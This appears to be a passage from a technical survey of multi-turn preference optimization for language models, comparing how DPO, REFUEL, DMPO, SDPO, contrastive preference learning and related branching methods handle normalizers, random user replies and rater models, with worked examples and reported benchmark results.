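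In each of the first four rows, both methods use data collected the same way. No user reply follows the branch in the last-turn pairs, so innovations cannot affect either loss. With those pairs, the squared loss does between 0.1 points worse and 1.0 points better. In the MT-MIXED row, where random replies follow the branch, it does 1.5 points better.

This is the direction we would expect if random replies harm the logistic loss, but the evidence is weak. With 500 conversations, the win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The losses also differ in that DPO uses only the order of the two scores, while the squared loss also uses the size of the gap.

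REFUEL uses the same loss as REBEL trained on the MT-MIXED data, and only the source of the prefixes differs. Taking prefixes from the current policy adds 2.5 points, so the prefixes account for more of REFUEL's 3.9-point lead over DPO on MT-MIXED data than the loss does. Gao and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift, in which a model trained on histories another policy wrote must later continue its own.

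REFUEL's advantage was largest late in the conversation. At turns four and five, it won 57.2% and 58.6% of comparisons with the original model, while the untrained 70B model won 53.0% and 55.4%. Over all five turns, however, the 70B model won more often, at 61.2%.

In a second setting, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and did not depend on the model's answers. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract. The best competing method, REBEL trained on last turns with prefixes from the current policy, won 80.2% and 73.4%. REBEL on MT-MIXED data won 78.6% on the Anthropic dialogues but only 34.4% on UltraInteract, so a shared prefix and a squared loss do not guarantee good results when the prefixes don't come from the current policy. Gao and colleagues did not include DPO in this setting. Varying how random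 the replies were would directly test whether innovations explain the difference between the losses, but they did not do this in either setting.

### Averaging rollouts before labeling

A developer who wants to keep the logistic loss can estimate each turn's expected score from several rollouts and only then compare the turns. For the risky reply, DPO gives these probabilities if the developer averages its scores and labels each pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities for the averages:

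| Rollouts averaged | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The correct answer is 0.50 in both columns. A smaller β requires more rollouts because DPO divides the remaining error by β.

The labels must stay probabilistic. If the turn with the higher average always wins, then with enough rollouts a reply that is better by 0.01 wins as reliably as one that is better by 10, and DPO increases the difference in log-ratios without limit. A similar loss of information can occur when developers score a step of a mathematical solution by its completions. In the "hard" version that Xiong and colleagues describe, a step gets full credit if any completion reaches the right answer. With eight completions, a step whose completions succeed 10% of the time gets full credit 57% of the time.

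The squared loss needs only one rollout per turn to be correct on average. Extra rollouts reduce its noise, but a developer can instead use the same computation for new branch points, which also show the model more situations.

### Innovations as a margin

The remedy that Xiong and colleagues proposed but did not test keeps the preference labels and the log-ratios of all turns. A value network would learn V from the soft Bellman equations. The developer would then estimate C, the sum of the innovations in each conversation, and add the difference to the loss as a margin:

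−log σ( difference in summed log-ratios + C of the preferred side − C of the rejected side ).

This loss is correct when the values are exact. When the user agrees to the redesign, the innovation of 3 accounts for the risky side's lead of 3, and when the user declines, the innovation of −1 accounts for its deficit. This leaves no difference for the log-ratios to fit, so the risky reply keeps its probability of 0.50. Unlike REFUEL, this approach targets the same penalized optimum as DPO's derivation.

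However, the margin must be accurate. If the value network underestimates both innovations by 10%, the risky reply gets a probability of 0.48. If it underestimates them by half, the probability is 0.44, hardly better than with no margin.

Each innovation also requires the average of V over replies the user might have sent but didn't. A simulated user can supply these replies, but a log of real conversations contains only one reply to each message. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a value network blurs the distinction between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning.

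### Preferences without a reward

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) drop the Bradley-Terry model. Their method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), starts from the probability that a rater prefers one finished conversation to another. It searches for a Nash equilibrium, which, setting aside a penalty for departing from a reference policy, is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of the comparisons.

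MTPO gives each turn a Q-value that depends on two policies. One policy continues the conversation from the current state, and the other, the comparison policy, generates a separate conversation from the opening prompt. The Q-value is the average probability that the first conversation wins, minus the later penalties. This average already includes the random replies in both conversations, so they need no separate correction.

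The comparison policy starts its conversation from the opening prompt so that the model can learn when an earlier turn has led it into a bad position. If it started from the current state instead, a policy compared with itself would win exactly half the time from every state, good or bad. Shani and colleagues prove that improving the policy at each state with these Q-values improves it overall. They also prove that MTPO converges to the equilibrium in problems small enough to store a separate policy for every state.

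They tested a version for language models on conversations in which a simulated teacher explains a topic to a simulated student. It outperformed single-turn methods and a multi-turn method that first fitted a reward model. In a car-selling game with explicit rewards, it matched reinforcement learning on those rewards, although it used only preference data.

MTPO optimizes how often raters prefer the result, which can differ from ranking by average score. The risky reply wins 44% of comparisons with the safe reply, so without a penalty the equilibrium policy never sends it, even though their average scores are equal. The reply with the rare disaster wins 72% of comparisons with the safe reply, so the equilibrium policy always sends it. MTPO is therefore correct for its objective, but that objective does not reflect how bad a rare loss is.

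### The same random seed in both branches

If the user is a simulator, a developer might give it the same random seed in both branches, so that both use the same random draws. For the squared loss, this can only change the variance, because the average of R_a − R_b is the difference of the two averages however the outcomes are correlated.

For the logistic loss, a shared seed can also change the bias, sometimes for the worse. Suppose users accept an ambitious proposal 25% of the time and a modest one 75% of the time. An accepted ambitious proposal scores 4, an accepted modest one scores 4/3, and a refusal scores 0. Both proposals average 1, so each should win half the comparisons.

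| How the two outcomes are related | Win rate of the ambitious proposal | Variance of the score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| Anyone who accepts the ambitious proposal also accepts the modest one | 0.46 | 2.7 |
| Anyone who accepts the ambitious proposal rejects the modest one | 0.40 | 5.3 |

A shared seed removes the bias only in special cases, such as when luck adds the same amount to both scores. It has no effect in the risky-reply example, because the safe reply always scores 1. When a language model plays the user, a shared seed may not produce similar luck, because the same random numbers can select unrelated words once the two conversations differ.

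In Gao and colleagues' second setting, the two branches share randomness more dependably because both receive the same later questions. An unusually hard question tends to lower both scores, so its effect partly cancels in their difference.

### Limits from finite data

Even a loss with the right minimum needs data from which the averages can be estimated. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* studies how well data from the reference policy allow this. If transitions are deterministic and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives any trajectory of H steps at most exp(H/β) times its reference probability. With random transitions, the ratio of these two probabilities also depends on the innovations, and the bound no longer holds.

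The paper proves a weaker guarantee for discounted problems, in which H is the effective length. If an event has probability p under the optimal policy, its probability under the reference policy is at least

exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β).

At β = H, this guarantee implies only that an outcome that occurs 10% of the time under the optimal policy could occur as rarely as six times in a billion under the reference policy. The deterministic bound would ensure at least 3.7%. The constants are probably loose, but the paper constructs problems in which the reference probability falls as p raised to a power greater than one.

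Another of its results shows how lucky outcomes can mislead a learner. In the example, one common action succeeds 75% of the time, and many rare actions each succeed 50% of the time but are tried only about once each in the dataset. A learner that treats observed frequencies as true success rates assigns 100% to every rare action that happened to succeed. If β is small enough, its policy chooses those actions at least half the time. The paper's own algorithm avoids this mistake by lowering its estimates for actions with few trials.

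These theorems cover problems with a limited number of states and observed rewards, so their sample sizes do not carry over to conversations. The second example still matters for REFUEL because a model rarely produces exactly the same long turn twice from the same history. The regression can therefore average out randomness in the outcomes only if the network treats similar turns alike. In Gao and colleagues' theorem, ε measures how far the network falls short of this. A network that memorized the outcome of each pair would fit its training data perfectly and still have a large ε.

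## Derivations that do not rely on a shared starting state

REFUEL and multi-turn DPO remove the normalizer by comparing continuations that start from the same state. Other derivations try to avoid requiring a shared starting state. Shi and colleagues penalize a model for changing how often it visits each state, which gives one normalizer for the whole problem instead of one per state. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) changes the assumption about what raters judge, so no normalizer appears in the comparison.

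### One normalizer for every state

Suppose a model holds many conversations. Its occupancy measure d(s,a) is the share of all its turns in which it was in state s and took turn a. (With a discount factor γ below one, the second turn of a conversation counts γ times as much as the first, the third γ² times, and so on.) In direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO), Shi and colleagues maximize

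average of r(s,a) over d − β · KL(d ‖ d_ref),

where d_ref is the occupancy measure of the reference policy. This is the single-exchange problem again, with a state and a turn together taking the place of an answer, so the solution has the same form:

d∗(s,a) = d_ref(s,a) exp(r(s,a)/β) / Z.

Z is now a sum over all states and turns, which makes it a single number. Solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = β log( d∗(s,a) / d_ref(s,a) ) + β log Z.

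The total reward of a T-turn conversation contains T copies of β log Z. If the preferred conversation has five turns and the rejected one has eight, three copies are left after the subtraction. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's total reward by its number of turns or, with a discount, by the sum of the discount weights. Each side then contains one copy, and the two cancel even if the conversations started from different states.

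The loss still needs d in terms of the model's own probabilities. In a conversation, only one route leads to each state, so the probability of arriving there and taking a turn is the product of the probabilities of everything on the way. The users' and tools' probabilities drop out of the ratio, as they do in multi-turn DPO. At turn t, this leaves ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_t, the sum of the log-ratios so far. The first turn's log-ratio appears in the term for every turn, and the last turn's appears only in its own. Collecting them gives turn t the weight

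w_t = ( γ^(t−1) − γ^T ) / ( 1 − γ^T ),

and the DMPO loss is

−log σ( sum of w_t ℓ_t on the preferred side − sum of w_t ℓ_t on the rejected side ).

In a four-turn conversation, the weights are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 when γ is close to one, and 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07 when γ is 0.5. As γ approaches zero, only the first turn counts. (The formula that Shi and colleagues print for d omits the probability of the current turn, but their published weights require it.)

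Dividing by length balances the copies of Z, but it also changes what raters are assumed to favor, which is now the conversation with the higher average reward per turn. In WebShop, one of the environments Shi and colleagues use, an agent buys a product in a simulated online shop and earns one reward between 0 and 1 at the end. With γ close to one, a perfect purchase after ten turns counts as 0.1, and a half-right purchase after four turns counts as 0.125. Under DMPO's preference model, raters therefore tend to favor the half-right purchase.

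The weights also depend on the length of the whole conversation, so a shared prefix no longer cancels in the loss when the two conversations differ in length. For example, the second turn has a weight of 0.75 in a four-turn conversation and 0.9 in a ten-turn one, so training changes its probability even if it is identical in both.

### Visit frequencies that no policy can produce

The formula for d∗ treats the frequency of each state and turn as a free choice, but a model can only visit a state as often as earlier turns lead there. The program-repair example, where turn one is either running the failing test (A) or opening the source file (B), shows the problem. With β = 1 and no discount, Z is 2.23 and the target frequencies are:

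| State and turn | Reference policy | Target d∗ |
|---|---|---|
| Start, A | 0.250 | 0.112 |
| Start, B | 0.250 | 0.112 |
| After A, repair scoring 2 | 0.125 | 0.415 |
| After A, repair scoring 0 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| After B, either repair | 0.250 | 0.305 |

The second turns add up to 0.776 and the first turns to 0.224. To match these totals, a model would have to take a second turn about 3.5 times as often as a first turn, although every conversation has exactly one of each. Shi and colleagues concede that the optimum may be unattainable because the next state is built from the current one, and they call DMPO a good approximation.

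To keep the target reachable, one can require that the model acts in each state exactly as often as it arrives there:

sum of d(s′,a′) over a′ = sum of d(s,a) P(s′|s,a) over s and a,

for every state s′ after the first, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that s′ follows. The standard method for such constraints, Lagrange multipliers, attaches a number ν(s) to each state. The reward formula becomes

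r(s,a) = β log( d∗(s,a) / d_ref(s,a) ) + c + ν(s) − E[ν(s′)],

with ν equal to zero once the conversation is over. The constant c plays the part of β log Z, but the terms in ν depend on the state. In the example, where every conversation has two turns, c can be set to zero, and ν is then 1.23 at the start, 1.33 after A and 1.11 after B. A single global constant cannot stand in for these.

The new terms behave like soft values. If replies are deterministic, the sum of these terms along a conversation telescopes, leaving only ν at the starting state, which cancels if both conversations start there. The sum also leaves terms similar to the value innovations if replies are random.

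The DMPO loss can be justified in a narrower setting. When every conversation has the same number of turns, the penalty on occupancy measures equals the ordinary penalty on the policy, with turn t's contribution multiplied by w_t. Early departures from the reference policy are penalized more because they change the frequency of everything that follows. The telescoping argument then works with w_t ℓ_t in place of ℓ_t. DMPO is exact if replies are deterministic, lengths are fixed, both conversations start from the same state, and raters compare discounted rewards on DMPO's scale. In the example, the larger penalty on turn one lowers the optimal probability of A from 0.61 to 0.55. But the cancellation again depends on the shared start, which the derivation was supposed to make unnecessary.

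### SDPO and segments of equal length

Kong and colleagues, in *SDPO*, adopt the occupancy argument and replace length normalization with a rule about data. They compare segments with the same number of turns, so that both sides contain the same number of copies of β log Z. The name stands for segment-level direct preference optimization, and they build each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads a conversation that went badly and picks out a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
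2. The model generates five new conversations from the history before that turn. The best one becomes the preferred side if it scores higher than the original.
3. GPT-4o selects the stretch of the preferred conversation, starting at the branch point, that made it better. The rejected side is the stretch of equal length from the original.

Every SDPO pair is a branch pair, although the derivation does not use the shared history to cancel Z. The loss is the multi-turn DPO loss applied to the two segments, so it weights all turns equally.

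Kong and colleagues criticize DMPO's length normalization as a heuristic without a rigorous proof. This is fair, since the step assumes a different preference model. They also argue that DMPO counts the discount twice, once in the occupancy measure and again when it adds up the rewards. This second criticism seems mistaken. The discount in the occupancy measure is the same for both policies, so it cancels from their ratio. The discount on the rewards is a separate assumption about raters, and it matches the objective, which also maximizes discounted rewards.

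Their own derivation has a gap where it turns occupancy measures into turn probabilities. They say that substituting *SDPO*'s occupancy formula into the preference model yields the equal-weight loss. Suppose each segment contains n turns by the model. The ratio of occupancy measures at each turn includes the log-ratios of all turns up to that point, so the sum over the segment is

n ℓ₁ + (n−1) ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_n,

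plus n copies of the prefix's log-ratios, which cancel between the two sides. Earlier turns should therefore weigh more. The formula as printed leaves out the current turn, as DMPO's does, and taken literally it gives weights of n−1, n−2 and so on down to zero. A one-turn segment would then contribute nothing. Neither version gives equal weights.

Equal weights follow from the telescoping identity with the ordinary penalty on the policy. This argument requires a shared branch point, which SDPO has, but the segments can be any length. However, SDPO truncates its segments and labels them by the scores of the full conversations, so the problem of truncated continuations applies whether or not the lengths match.

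### DMPO's results in 2024

Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on WebShop, ScienceWorld (elementary science experiments in a text environment) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). The preferred trajectory in each pair came from an expert. In their "noisy" setting, the rejected trajectory was one in which a fine-tuned model had repeated actions or produced meaningless words. The table gives average rewards over three training seeds. "Unseen" tasks differ in kind from those in training.

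| Test set | Llama-2 7B, DPO | Llama-2 7B, DMPO | Mistral v0.2 7B, DPO | Mistral v0.2 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by a small margin. Shi and colleagues also removed the degenerate trajectories and compared DMPO with ETO, which weights every turn equally. With Llama-2, DMPO scored 0.701 against ETO's 0.698 on WebShop, 0.724 against 0.685 on seen ScienceWorld tasks, and 0.617 against 0.611 on unseen ones. They attribute the gains partly to the cancelled normalizer.

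Their other findings suggest that the weighting matters more. The best γ was small in the noisy setting and larger with clean data. A small γ reduces the weight on late turns, where a trajectory that has degenerated into repetition contains little useful information. When they sorted the noisy trajectories by length, ordinary DPO got rapidly worse as the rejected side grew longer, while DMPO did not. A long rejected side gives DPO many turns whose probability it can lower, and meaningless repetition is easy to make less likely, so the model can reduce the loss without learning much from the expert. This would happen even if no normalizer were left over. DMPO also had an extra setting to tune, γ, and the search covered ten values of it.

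### SDPO's results on SOTOPIA

Kong and colleagues used SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two characters with private goals talk to each other. One might want to go camping for the weekend and the other to stay in the city. GPT-4o scores how far each character achieves its goal, from 0 to 10, and what happens to the relationship, from −5 to 5. They first trained Llama-3.1 8B to imitate GPT-4-turbo's conversations, then applied each preference method:

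| Method | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o | Goal, with GPT-4o-mini | Relationship, self-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 | 3.05 |
| DPO on the faulty turn | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 | 3.28 |
| ETO | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 | 3.39 |
| DMPO | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 | 3.37 |
| SDPO | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 | 3.69 |

ETO and DMPO used the same pairs of complete conversations, so comparing them is the cleanest test of DMPO's theory. If an uncancelled Z were harming ETO, DMPO should do better, but their scores are almost identical. They were also almost identical with Mistral v0.3, where DMPO scored 8.34 in self-chat and ETO scored 8.30.

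SDPO's lead is harder to interpret because SDPO differed in both its data and its choice of turns. All scores come from a single test run. If individual goal scores have a standard deviation of about 2, the average over the 450 self-chat tasks has a standard error of about 0.09, so SDPO's 0.27 lead over ETO is suggestive but not overwhelming. SDPO also came first in every column, and did so again with Mistral.

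An ablation varied the length of the two segments after the branch point. These lengths include both speakers' turns, so a three-turn segment contains two turns by the trained model.

| Rejected length | Preferred length | Goal, self-chat | Goal, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | Same as rejected | 8.56 | 8.13 |
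| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed |
| To the end | To the end | 8.19 | 7.97 |

"Collapsed" means the model could no longer hold a normal conversation. Kong and colleagues take the table as support for their derivation because unequal segments, which leave copies of Z uncancelled, performed worse than equal ones.

However, a leftover Z is a poor explanation for the collapses. On their account, every pair with lengths 3 and 1 has the same constant missing from the logistic function. Leaving out a constant changes the size of each pair's gradient but not its direction, so it is hard to see how this could destroy the model when the rejected side is longer and do little harm when the preferred side is longer.

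A simpler explanation is the number of turns whose probability training raises or lowers. In both collapses, the rejected side is longer. With a rejected length of 3 and a preferred length of 1, training lowers the probability of two of the model's turns for each one it raises. These turns share many features, such as grammar and format. When the numbers match, the effects on those shared features roughly cancel, but here the net effect is to make ordinary, fluent replies less likely. When the preferred side is longer, the net effect is reversed and resembles further imitation training. Consistent with this, the score for a rejected length of 1 and a preferred length of 3 (7.77) is close to the score for imitation alone (7.81).

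Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected side's sum by a factor below one, usually 0.5, to keep the policy close to the data. A factor of 0.5 would make the total weights equal on a pair with two rejected turns and one preferred turn. Testing it on the settings that collapsed would show whether the imbalance caused the collapse.

The row for continuations that run to the end is the most informative about the normalizer. Their lengths generally differ, yet the telescoping identity predicts no leftover Z, because they share a branch point and are complete. Training worked, and the result beat single-turn DPO. It was still worse than short, equal segments, for which there are several possible reasons:

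- The later turns often contain pleasantries, and the loss treats all of them on the rejected side as mistakes. GPT-4o's selection cut at least two later turns in 83% of the 1,019 pairs.
- The partner's replies are random, so including the later turns lets the model fit luck, which REFUEL avoids by leaving them out.
- The preferred conversation is the best of five, so it is more likely than usual to contain a cooperative partner.

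The last problem also affects the short segments, since their labels come from the full conversations too. Truncation leaves the values at the two end states uncancelled, which is a theoretical drawback, but in practice it keeps the training signal close to the mistake. In this experiment the practical benefit seems to have outweighed the drawback.

Branching alone did not produce the gain. Training on ETO's pairs of whole conversations scored 8.29, while training on complete continuations from the faulty turn scored 8.19. Starting from scratch also produced better conversations to learn from. The best of five had an average goal score of 8.78, compared with 8.62 for the best of five after branching. SDPO scored higher despite using slightly worse examples, which again suggests that the gain came from the choice of turns.

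### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The derivations so far assume that raters respond to rewards. Suppose that in one support conversation, the model deals skilfully with a furious customer who leaves half satisfied, and in another, it deals carelessly with a friendly customer who leaves happy. A rater who judges outcomes prefers the second conversation, but a rater who judges the model's decisions prefers the first.

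Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret. The regret of a turn is V(s) − Q(s,a), or how much the turn gives up compared with the best that was possible in that state. Regret is therefore the advantage with its sign reversed. In contrastive preference learning (CPL), Hejna and colleagues turn this into a training method. The chance that a rater prefers one segment to another is

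σ( sum of advantages on the first side − sum of advantages on the second side ).

In the penalized problem, a turn's optimal advantage is its log-ratio, so replacing the optimal policy with the policy in training gives the multi-turn DPO loss again. This derivation does not need soft values to cancel. Each advantage already measures a turn relative to the value of its own state, so the segments may start anywhere. The advantage also averages over the replies that could follow, so it does not depend on which reply happened to come. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from raters who judge segments by their advantages, and the proof allows random transitions. Their main version has no reference policy and uses β log π(a|s) as the advantage. They give the log-ratio version in an appendix and describe it as essentially a multi-step generalization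 of DPO. Single-exchange DPO is the special case in which both segments are one turn long and start from the same state.

Under the regret model, the DPO formula is correct for the earlier cross-prompt example. It predicted that raters would choose the weaker answer to the easy question 27% of the time, which is wrong for raters who go by reward but right for raters who go by regret. Likewise, raters who go by regret would choose the reply with a 1% risk of disaster over the safe reply about once in 8,000 comparisons, even when they had seen only conversations in which nothing went wrong.

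CPL therefore combines a familiar loss with a different assumption about raters. A developer who adopts its derivation without changing how raters judge will train the same model as before, with the same errors.

### What each kind of judgment leaves over

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separate regret from a third possibility, the change in expected return. A rater of this kind adds up the rewards in a segment, adds the value of the state where it ends and subtracts the value of the state where it began. Using soft values, all three can be written in terms of log-ratios:

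| What raters compare | Equivalent sum | Missing from the DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards within the segment | log-ratios + V(start) − V(end) + innovations | start value, end value and innovations |
| Change in expected return | log-ratios + innovations | innovations |
| Regret | log-ratios | nothing |

Knox and colleagues show that the reward and regret models make the same predictions when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in terminal states. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* restates this result. The telescoping identity justifies multi-turn DPO under the same conditions.

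<br>

The table simplifies the relationship between regret and log-ratios. Knox and colleagues define regret relative to the best possible policy, without a penalty for departing from a reference model, but log-ratios equal advantages only when that penalty is included. In the repair example, A makes a final reward of 2 possible and B only 1. A rater who has the best play in mind sees a gap of 1, but the log-ratios differ by only 0.43 at β = 1. They differ by 0.93 at β = 0.1, so the mismatch is small for the values of β that developers often use. Hejna and colleagues suggest that raters might judge relative to a reference policy if they see only a fixed set of behaviors, but they do not test this premise.

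### Which model raters follow

Knox and colleagues give an example in which most people would probably not judge by reward alone. One car is speeding toward a brick wall but has not hit it yet. Another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has earned more reward so far, because the scrape lowers the second car's reward, but the second was driven better.

They tested this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost points for moving, earned 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than reward within the segment did, and reward functions learned under the regret model led to better policies. But moves on the grid had deterministic results, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that regret then equals the change in expected return. The study is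 therefore good evidence that people take account of where a segment starts and ends, but it cannot show whether they overlook luck, as multi-turn DPO requires when users reply at random.

Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge paths by either regret or total reward, and that instructions can influence which they use. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the same kind of task. In one experiment with 124 participants, showing people each path's regret or total reward moved their choices toward the displayed quantity. In another, with ten participants per group, training people to calculate one of the quantities had the same effect. When people trained on one task and then judged another, only the training on total reward carried over. The researchers think that learning regret and then a new task was too tiring. Rewording the question also helped, but only for some models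 in some settings.

Judging conversations by regret requires even more of raters, who must know what a better reply would have been and how other users might have responded to it. Telling raters to ignore luck may help, but a rater who has just read the user's enthusiastic answer cannot easily imagine not having seen it.

When the judge is an AI, the developer's scoring instructions partly determine whether it measures outcomes or regret. GPT-4o's goal score in SOTOPIA measures an outcome. When SDPO has GPT-4o look for the faulty turn, the judgment is closer to one of regret. Three of the researchers checked 40 of these choices and on average found 27 correct, 2 incorrect and 11 ambiguous, meaning reasonable but hard to call the best. These results are encouraging for using GPT-4o to locate mistakes, but the preference labels in SDPO still came from the outcome scores.

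CPL's experiments mostly do not test whether human raters judge segments by regret. On six simulated robot tasks, Hejna and colleagues generated the preferences from estimated regret, so the assumption was true by construction. They estimated regret from the rewards and the values at both ends of each segment, which is valid only when transitions are deterministic. With one comparison for every two segments and direct access to the robot's state, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than a method that first learns a reward function. On four datasets with 100 or 500 real human preferences, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109 on one, where the two other methods scored 89 and 87, but 48 on another, where they scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences in the second dataset did not follow regret, because one person had produced them using preplanned rules. *Offline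 Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still builds on the model, using the version of CPL with a reference policy.

### Segments of different lengths under the regret model

Knox et al. and Hejna et al. work with segments of equal length, which Shi et al. consider a serious limitation of CPL. The regret formula doesn't require equal lengths, since it has no normalizer to balance, but the assumption about raters becomes less plausible when lengths differ.

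Without a reference policy, each turn's score is β log π(a|s), which is never positive for text, so a longer reply or conversation usually has a lower total. Log-ratios avoid this because they can have either sign, but their totals can still favor longer conversations. Suppose two conversations start from different states and have two and four turns, and every turn is the best available, with a log-ratio of 0.57, like the better repair after A. The totals are 1.13 and 2.26, and the formula predicts that raters prefer the longer conversation 76% of the time. A rater using the ordinary sense of regret would be indifferent, because neither conversation contains a mistake.

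If raters respond to rewards, restricting the data to equal lengths also loses information about whether extra steps are worthwhile. Knox and colleagues consider a task in which an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. If two points are added to every step, the agent gains one point per step instead, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. But the change adds the same amount to any two segments of equal length, so preferences between them stay the same. A support agent trained only on such comparisons could not learn whether an extra turn is worth the customer's time. Complete conversations of different lengths do contain that information, and the multi-turn DPO loss can use it without correcting for length if the conversations share a starting state and the replies are deterministic.

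## Which conditions recent branching methods meet

Four facts about a training pipeline determine which terms don't cancel in its loss: whether both continuations start from the same state, whether they run to the end, whether replies or tool outputs are random, and which turns the loss includes. Few papers discuss all four, but readers can usually work them out from the algorithm and the training settings.

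Four recent pipelines use DPO. *Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a counseling model on branched conversations with simulated patients. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* branches both the coach's and the client's turns. *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) pairs whole tool-use dialogues that share only their opening. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) pairs whole runs of a tool-using agent and adds a second loss on single turns.

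Two other methods, Tree-GRPO and BranPO, use reinforcement learning, but their developers explain them partly by analogy with DPO. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose Tree-GRPO in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and Zhao and colleagues developed BranPO.

| Method | Same starting state? | Run to the end? | Random replies or outputs? | Turns in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Tree Optimization | Yes | No, the label covers at most five more messages | Yes, if there is look-ahead | First differing turn |
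| Health-coaching trees | Yes | To a limit of eight coach turns | Yes, but the label averages over them | First differing turn |
| DiaTool-DPO | Yes, the opening request | Mostly | Yes, but a rule sets the label | All, with unequal weights |
| Trajectory-level DPO | Yes, the query | To a limit of three turns | Mostly no, apart from live search | All |
| Turn-level loss added to it | Usually not | The label comes from the finished run | Mostly no, apart from live search | One turn on each side |
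| Tree-GRPO | Yes | Yes | No with a fixed index, possibly with live search | All |
| BranPO | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | All, with separate credit for the prefix |

### Two methods that train on one turn

In Preference Tree Optimization, the counselor model samples several candidate turns from the same history. The model and a simulated patient then continue each candidate for a few messages, and an evaluator scores each resulting conversation on session satisfaction and rapport. The highest- and lowest-scoring candidates form a pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. GPT-3.5 plays both the patient and the evaluator.

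Baruch and colleagues do not write out their loss or mention the normalizer. But each training example is a history with two candidate turns, as the single-exchange derivation requires, so V at the branch point cancels. The look-ahead messages affect only the label. REFUEL makes the same separation but fits the size of the score difference, while DPO here uses only its sign.

The label has two weaknesses. First, the look-ahead is short. Its five messages contain three patient replies and two counselor turns, whereas conversations with the untrained model average 43.7 turns. Second, each candidate gets only one random continuation, so picking the best and worst candidates also selects for lucky and unlucky patient replies. In the risky-reply example, this kind of selection from five rollouts reduced the probability of an equally good reply from 0.50 to 0.12. The algorithm does keep the lucky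 reply out of later histories, because it generates a new patient reply after choosing the winning turn instead of reusing the one from the look-ahead.

Baruch and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for seven rounds without look-ahead and seven with it, testing each model on 96 patient profiles. Without look-ahead, the evaluator scores the candidate turn before any reply, so luck in later replies cannot affect the label. The models with look-ahead still scored higher in all seven rounds. The best of them averaged 3.98, against 3.78 for the best without look-ahead and 3.45 for the original model. The difference between the two best models was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.08), though it was for rapport (p = 0.03). Seeing some consequences of a turn may therefore be worth the added noise, but the same evaluator supplied both the training labels and the test scores.

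The health-coaching method averages out more of the randomness. Each tree has one client persona, set in the client model's instructions, so the hidden information is the same in every branch. The coach and client models each branch three ways at the fourth coach turn and again at the sixth, producing 81 dialogues that all stop at the eighth.

A language model scores every coach turn from 1 to 5 on encouraging the client to talk about change, handling reluctance, and empathy. A candidate's value on each measure is its own score plus a discounted average of the values that follow. One candidate beats another if it is at least as good on all three measures and better on at least one. In the general description, the method compares turns at the same level of a tree, which could include turns with different histories, but according to the implementation details it compares only the three candidates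 at one branching point.

*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* gives the ordinary DPO loss for one utterance without discussing the normalizer. V cancels for the coach because both candidates have the same history. It also cancels for the client model, which trains on pairs of replies to the same coach turn. In these pairs, the preferred reply is the one after which the coach does worse. The coach's reference policy is its previous version and the client's is its original fine-tuned version, but each pair uses only one reference policy.

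Stopping at eight coach turns probably has little effect on the labels. As printed, the discount of 0.5 applies to client utterances as well as coach utterances, so each coach turn's score counts for a quarter as much as the previous one's. Scores after the eighth turn could change the difference between two candidates at the second branching point by at most 0.08. A larger problem is that the comparison rule produces the same label for a small lead as for a large one. Averaging removes some of the luck but doesn't change this.

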